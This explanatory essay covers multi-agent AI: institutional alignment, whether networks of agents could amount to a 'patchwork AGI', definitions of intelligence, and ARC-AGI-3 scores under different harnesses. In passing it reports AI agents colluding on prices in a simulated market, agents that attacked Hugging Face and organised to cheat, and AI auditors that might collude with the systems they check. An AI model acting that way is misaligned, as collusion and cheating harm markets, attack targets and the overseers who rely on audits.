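Developers usually align a model through human feedback, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt that this can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely on defined roles as well as on people being good. A courtroom, for example, works because the judge, lawyers and jury each have a role, whoever fills it. The "institutional alignment" they propose would give agents similar roles and rules, and would set AI systems to check one another. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring system for discrimination, while a court's AI checks the government's own systems.

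Evans and colleagues don't test this proposal, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues provide some evidence for enforceable rules in general. In one version of their market, they gave agents a written ban on collusion, which brought no reliable improvement. In another, software checked the market's results for evidence of collusion and applied penalties from a public set of rules, and severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

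*Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) gives the principle behind such penalties as

$$u_i^I(a)=u_i(a)-S_i(a)$$

where $u_i(a)$ is what agent $i$ gains from action $a$, $S_i(a)$ is the penalty, and $u_i^I(a)$ is what remains. In the two-product example, collusion earns each firm an extra 278. If the institution detects it half the time, the fine must exceed 556 to make it unprofitable on average.

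The experiment tested its creators' own system in a market with two firms and public results. The penalties and the main measures of collusion both relied on market outcomes, so agents might have been able to collude in ways that neither detected. A real economy would have many more agents and much less public information.

The same paper on the institutional turn also identifies a weakness in the comparison with human societies. People often follow rules because of moral commitments or concern for their reputation, even when nobody is watching. The paper argues that we can't assume AI agents have reliably absorbed such values, so their institutions must depend entirely on formal penalties. That makes detecting violations much more important. Penalties may also have little effect on an agent that its owner can delete and replace with a fresh copy, unless the owner has to pay.

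AI auditors could also fail, by sharing the blind spots of the systems they examine or by cooperating with those systems. Institutions can also serve bad purposes. Within a few days, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had developed coordinators, recruiters and rules for sharing equipment, all of which helped them cheat.

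## What counts as general intelligence when the system is a group

Companies also have coordinators, recruiters and rules for sharing equipment, which help them do things no individual could. If a group of agents can count as an AGI, a large company might seem to qualify already.

### Whether a large firm already qualifies

*Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation* summarises a common argument that companies are already misaligned superintelligences because they can think about the world in general, outperform individuals at many cognitive tasks, and have goals that differ from humanity's.

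Companies excel at work that can be divided, but Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out that some tasks can't be. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better at the board game Go than pick its strongest player, who would probably have lost to the world champion. Arbital groups corporate strategy with Go, because people can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. These are examples rather than measurements, but they make it hard to call a company superhuman at everything.

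A large firm is still more broadly capable than any person. The main reason it is not an AGI is that its breadth comes from its human staff, so it is not artificial.

Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, uses that word differently. He groups machines, bureaucracies and markets together because people invented them to process more information than a single mind can. Each reduces the world to narrow inputs, such as bits, entries on a form or prices, and finds patterns in them without understanding their causes. This grouping is helpful for thinking about regulation, his main concern. But he also wrote that people had a monopoly on conceptual thought, and that senior staff supply it to bureaucracies. On his account, then, a bureaucracy without people would have no general intelligence.

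The same thought experiment helps to separate three kinds of group:

| Group | What people contribute | What would remain without them |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that uses AI tools | Goals, judgement and much of the work | Tools with nobody to direct them |
| A patchwork AGI with human members | Narrow expert jobs and physical work | A system that can still set goals and plan, but has gaps |
| A fully artificial collective | Nothing during the work | The whole system |

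Tomašev and colleagues call the middle case a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense. Its status depends on what the agents ask people to do. An agent that asks a pharmacist whether two drugs interact gets one fact, but an agent that asks what to do about the patient relies on the pharmacist's general judgement.

Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence by a comparison of this kind, under which a system would qualify if adding a large group of people made virtually no difference to its performance. They preferred another definition, partly because readers might conclude that people would be obsolete, when people would still have to decide which results were worth having. For a mixed group, the comparison can show a matter of degree, since the less the group's ability falls when people leave, the more of its generality is artificial.

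### How the main definitions apply to groups

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule that turns everything it has seen so far into its next action. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$ and is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

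The policy can be anything that produces actions, including a person pressing buttons, so a committee or a million agents would also qualify. The group only needs to receive one stream of observations and send one stream of actions, but an open market of agents serving thousands of separate customers has no obvious single stream. The environment waits for each action, so a group is not penalized for taking a long time or exchanging a huge number of messages.

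In this invented example with three environments, the network always picks the best member for the environment it is in:

| | 1-bit environment | 2-bit environment | 3-bit environment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Agent X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.475 |
| Agent Y | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.438 |
| Agent Z | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.338 |
| Network | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.738 |

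The network outscores its best member by a wide margin, although a real one would lose some reward while it worked out which environment it faced. Y and Z improve on X by the same amount in their best environments, but Y adds twice as much to the network's score because its environment takes one bit less to describe. A specialist in an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe would add less than $10^{-300}$. Describing the task of reading X-rays surely takes more bits than that, so a group that combined human professions would gain almost nothing from its specialists. The measure applies to groups in principle, but it mostly rewards the ability to learn in simple environments.

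That result depends on the computer used to measure program length. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), choosing a suitable computer can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. Someone could therefore choose a computer on which X-ray reading has a very short description. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says that the measure is purely theoretical and can't score real agents directly.

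In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objects to scoring skill alone, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests based on unfamiliar puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

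By this standard, a network is judged on how well it copes with a new task, so it gets no credit for having a ready-made specialist for every known one. Suppose one agent needs 200 actions to learn a game. Ten agents exploring it in parallel and sharing what they find might each need only 30. The group would learn the game in much less time but use 300 actions in total, so it would be less efficient with experience. In Drexler's model, the test would apply to the services that develop new services.

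In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined levels of AGI by comparing systems with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "Competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. Almost no individual reaches the 90th percentile at everything, but a network with a strong specialist in each field could.

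Such a network might skip AGI. It would become general only when it covered the last important field, and by then it would be expert in all of them. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and ASI. They don't need to distinguish individuals from collectives when defining ASI, because they compare it with large groups, but the distinction still matters for AGI, which they compare with a single person.

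Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, deliberately exclude the collective standard. They compare an AI with one well-educated adult and say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their score gives equal weight to ten abilities from a well-tested model of human cognition, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

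A network could take the same tests. One that sent each test to the better of those two models would score 57%, the same as GPT-5 alone, because GPT-4 did not lead on any ability. A network of models with different strengths would gain more, but some abilities are hard to divide between models. One test of working memory requires a system to handle information from several senses together, so separate text and sound specialists would have to pass that information back and forth, which could lower their scores for speed.

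A network might also store its memories in a database. It is unclear whether that would count, since Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities rather than workarounds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes this kind of definition as requiring parity across the full profile. On that reading, a system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90% and still not be an AGI.

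### Where the system ends

Anyone who applies these definitions to a group has to decide what counts as part of it. The same problem already affects tests of single models. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, depending on its harness.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved its private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. ARC Prize tried both with different amounts of reasoning:

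| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained in July that the official harness hid Sol's ability. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history, while no leading model on the official leaderboard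 got past the first.

The difference resembles what is lost when one worker hands a job to another. Without its earlier reasoning, Astra was a little like a series of workers who each left notes for the next, while the adapter made it more like one worker who remembers the job. Whether a system behaves as an individual or a group can therefore depend on a software setting.

ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with software designed for it. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer in one respect, because the human participants remembered their earlier moves. A third setup, called PRO-LONG, also let Astra write and run programs, such as a maze solver. The participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its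 tools.

No general theory of agents settles where to draw a system's boundary. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, note that some broad definitions of an agent could include a thermostat or even a soap bubble. They prefer to study whole systems, but a tester still has to decide what each system includes.

A practical way to test a group is to fix the system's boundary beforehand, keep it the same for every task and count the cost of everything inside it. If engineers choose a new harness for each task, they are doing part of the orchestrator's job and belong inside the boundary too. Even a near-perfect score would show ability only on the kind of task tested. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, because the games in ARC Prize's test have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

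### Whether groups have a general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor common to these tests *g*, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on this work.

In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained about 43% of the variation in the first of their two studies. The researchers called this factor collective intelligence, or *c*. It predicted how well groups later played checkers against a computer, while the members' average and highest intelligence were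 weak predictors. Groups scored higher when members were better at reading emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

The 43% figure is less impressive than it sounds. In a study with five tasks, a correlation of only 0.29 between each pair would produce it, and unrelated tasks would give about 20%.

In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from this and later studies and found little support for a single general factor. They argued that a few groups making little effort on every task could produce much the same pattern. In 2021 Christoph Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and found strong support for the factor. They also found that how members worked together mattered more than individual skill. Woolley was one of the researchers, so the result is not independent confirmation, but it used far more data than the original experiments.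 The factor is probably real, though its strength is still in dispute.

A general factor in group performance would not show that any group is generally intelligent. It describes differences between groups, so it could appear in a sample of school teams that all failed at most adult work. For AI, the factor would be useful mainly for prediction. If it existed among groups of agents, researchers could use a group's results on a few tests to predict a lot about how it would do on others.

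The experiments by Kim and colleagues give some reason to doubt that there is a common factor, because teams with an orchestrator did best on financial research and worst on command-line work. But those figures measure how much teams gained or lost compared with single agents, and six benchmarks are too few to rule one out.

### When a group disagrees with its members

A group can also hold a view that most of its members reject. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit illustrate this with a court of three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

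| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting included, can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it must accept any consistent set of opinions, give every member equal weight and apply the same rule to each question.

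The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting on only the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third. It will then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree.

A group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose three agents may release a program only if it is correct, secure and legal, and each agent doubts a different one of these. If they vote on each condition separately, each will pass two to one, so the group will release the program even though every member thinks it shouldn't. A developer who asked each agent separately would expect the group not to release it.

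List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can be an agent, with beliefs and goals that don't simply copy those of its members. To act consistently over time, the group needs a way to notice and resolve contradictions. An orchestrator could do this for a patchwork. But if the orchestrator settled every disagreement by itself, the group's views would mostly be the orchestrator's own, and the group would look more like one agent with many tools.

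A network can also be very capable without being an agent. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish group agents, such as fully automated firms, from systems more like financial markets, in which separate decisions combine through prices. A market of specialists might meet every customer's request without having a goal of its own. Such a market could satisfy a task-based definition of AGI, but arguments about an AGI resisting shutdown would apply poorly to it.

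### Whether an archipelago of experts is intelligent

Some researchers think that even a network able to do every task could lack intelligence. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse square law, which describes gravity, sound and electric forces in the same simple form. They contrast the law with a vast collection of calculators, each with its own narrow use.

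The philosopher Daniel Kilov replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that few people would pass such a test. He cites an experiment in which people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had already read a story about a general who attacked a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. In one version of the experiment, only three of 15 found the solution without being told that the story was relevant.

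Expertise also transfers poorly. Neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart patients, and radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo. Kilov cites a study in which better bridge players found it harder to adapt to arbitrary new rules, although Legg and Hutter thought Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable chess player if the rules changed. Kilov bases his claim that an archipelago of separate expert systems would be generally intelligent on this evidence of poor transfer.

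His evidence is a good reason not to demand elegant unifying ideas from an AGI, but a weaker reason to call the archipelago general, because a fixed set of experts can't acquire new skills as people can. The neurologist could have trained as a cardiologist, and both can learn to drive, cook and follow the rules of an unfamiliar game. In another version of the radiation experiment, every participant found the solution after the researchers told them to use the story, so people could apply the idea once they knew it was relevant. The Krakauers and Mitchell also cite experiments in which people learned from a few minutes of instruction what other primates learned only through long trial and error.

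Kilov suggests that scientists who make several breakthroughs may just be lucky, because a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in their career. But the study he cites, by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, also found lasting differences between scientists in how much impact their papers have. Luck may determine when a scientist's best work appears, but it doesn't explain those differences.

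Recent models also don't fit the category of calculators well. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own notation for tracking them. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The games are simple, but this is closer to solving new problems efficiently than to looking up stored answers. A single model did this, which strengthens the case that the first system able to learn any human skill will be a single model rather than a group.

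### How to recognise a patchwork AGI

Besides checking whether a network of agents routinely solves problems that no member can, Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the most complex tasks that its best groups complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

Task performance is the most direct evidence, but a group can seem to have a new ability when it has only had more attempts. If one agent solves a problem 40% of the time, ten independent copies will include at least one success 99.4% of the time. With a reliable checker, the group would solve the problem routinely, even though its members all have the same skills. A fair test would therefore give the best member the same tools, total budget and number of attempts as the group. Kim and colleagues' experiments came close to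 this, but a test for AGI would have to cover far more kinds of work, including tasks that nobody had prepared the group's specialists for.

Another check is to remove every agent with a particular skill and see whether the network gets worse at tasks that need it. In Holos, when the agents chosen first failed, their substitutes did just as well, which suggested that its agents were interchangeable. Testers would also have to check that no single agent is generally intelligent on its own, starting with the orchestrator.

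Nobody could test every possible group. A thousand agents can form about 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four. Observers would have to focus on the groups that actually form, so they could miss an ability that appears only when someone introduces a better orchestrator.

Looking for clusters of agents could help show where to test, but a cluster by itself is poor evidence of general ability. The message board used in the attack on Hugging Face would have stood out as a cluster, yet its members were copies of general-purpose models pursuing one narrow project. The agents that translated Bun would have been easier to miss because they coordinated mainly through shared files. Tomašev and colleagues also note that a group's membership keeps changing, because agents can copy themselves, create helpers or disappear.

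If general ability grew gradually, observers would need to follow a trend instead of waiting for a threshold. The most informative trend would be the performance gap between the network and its best member on the same tasks and budget. If that gap widened across many fields while every member still fell short of a typical person, that would be strong evidence that a patchwork AGI was forming. If the network improved while the gap shrank, its progress would come mainly from better models, one of which might become general first.
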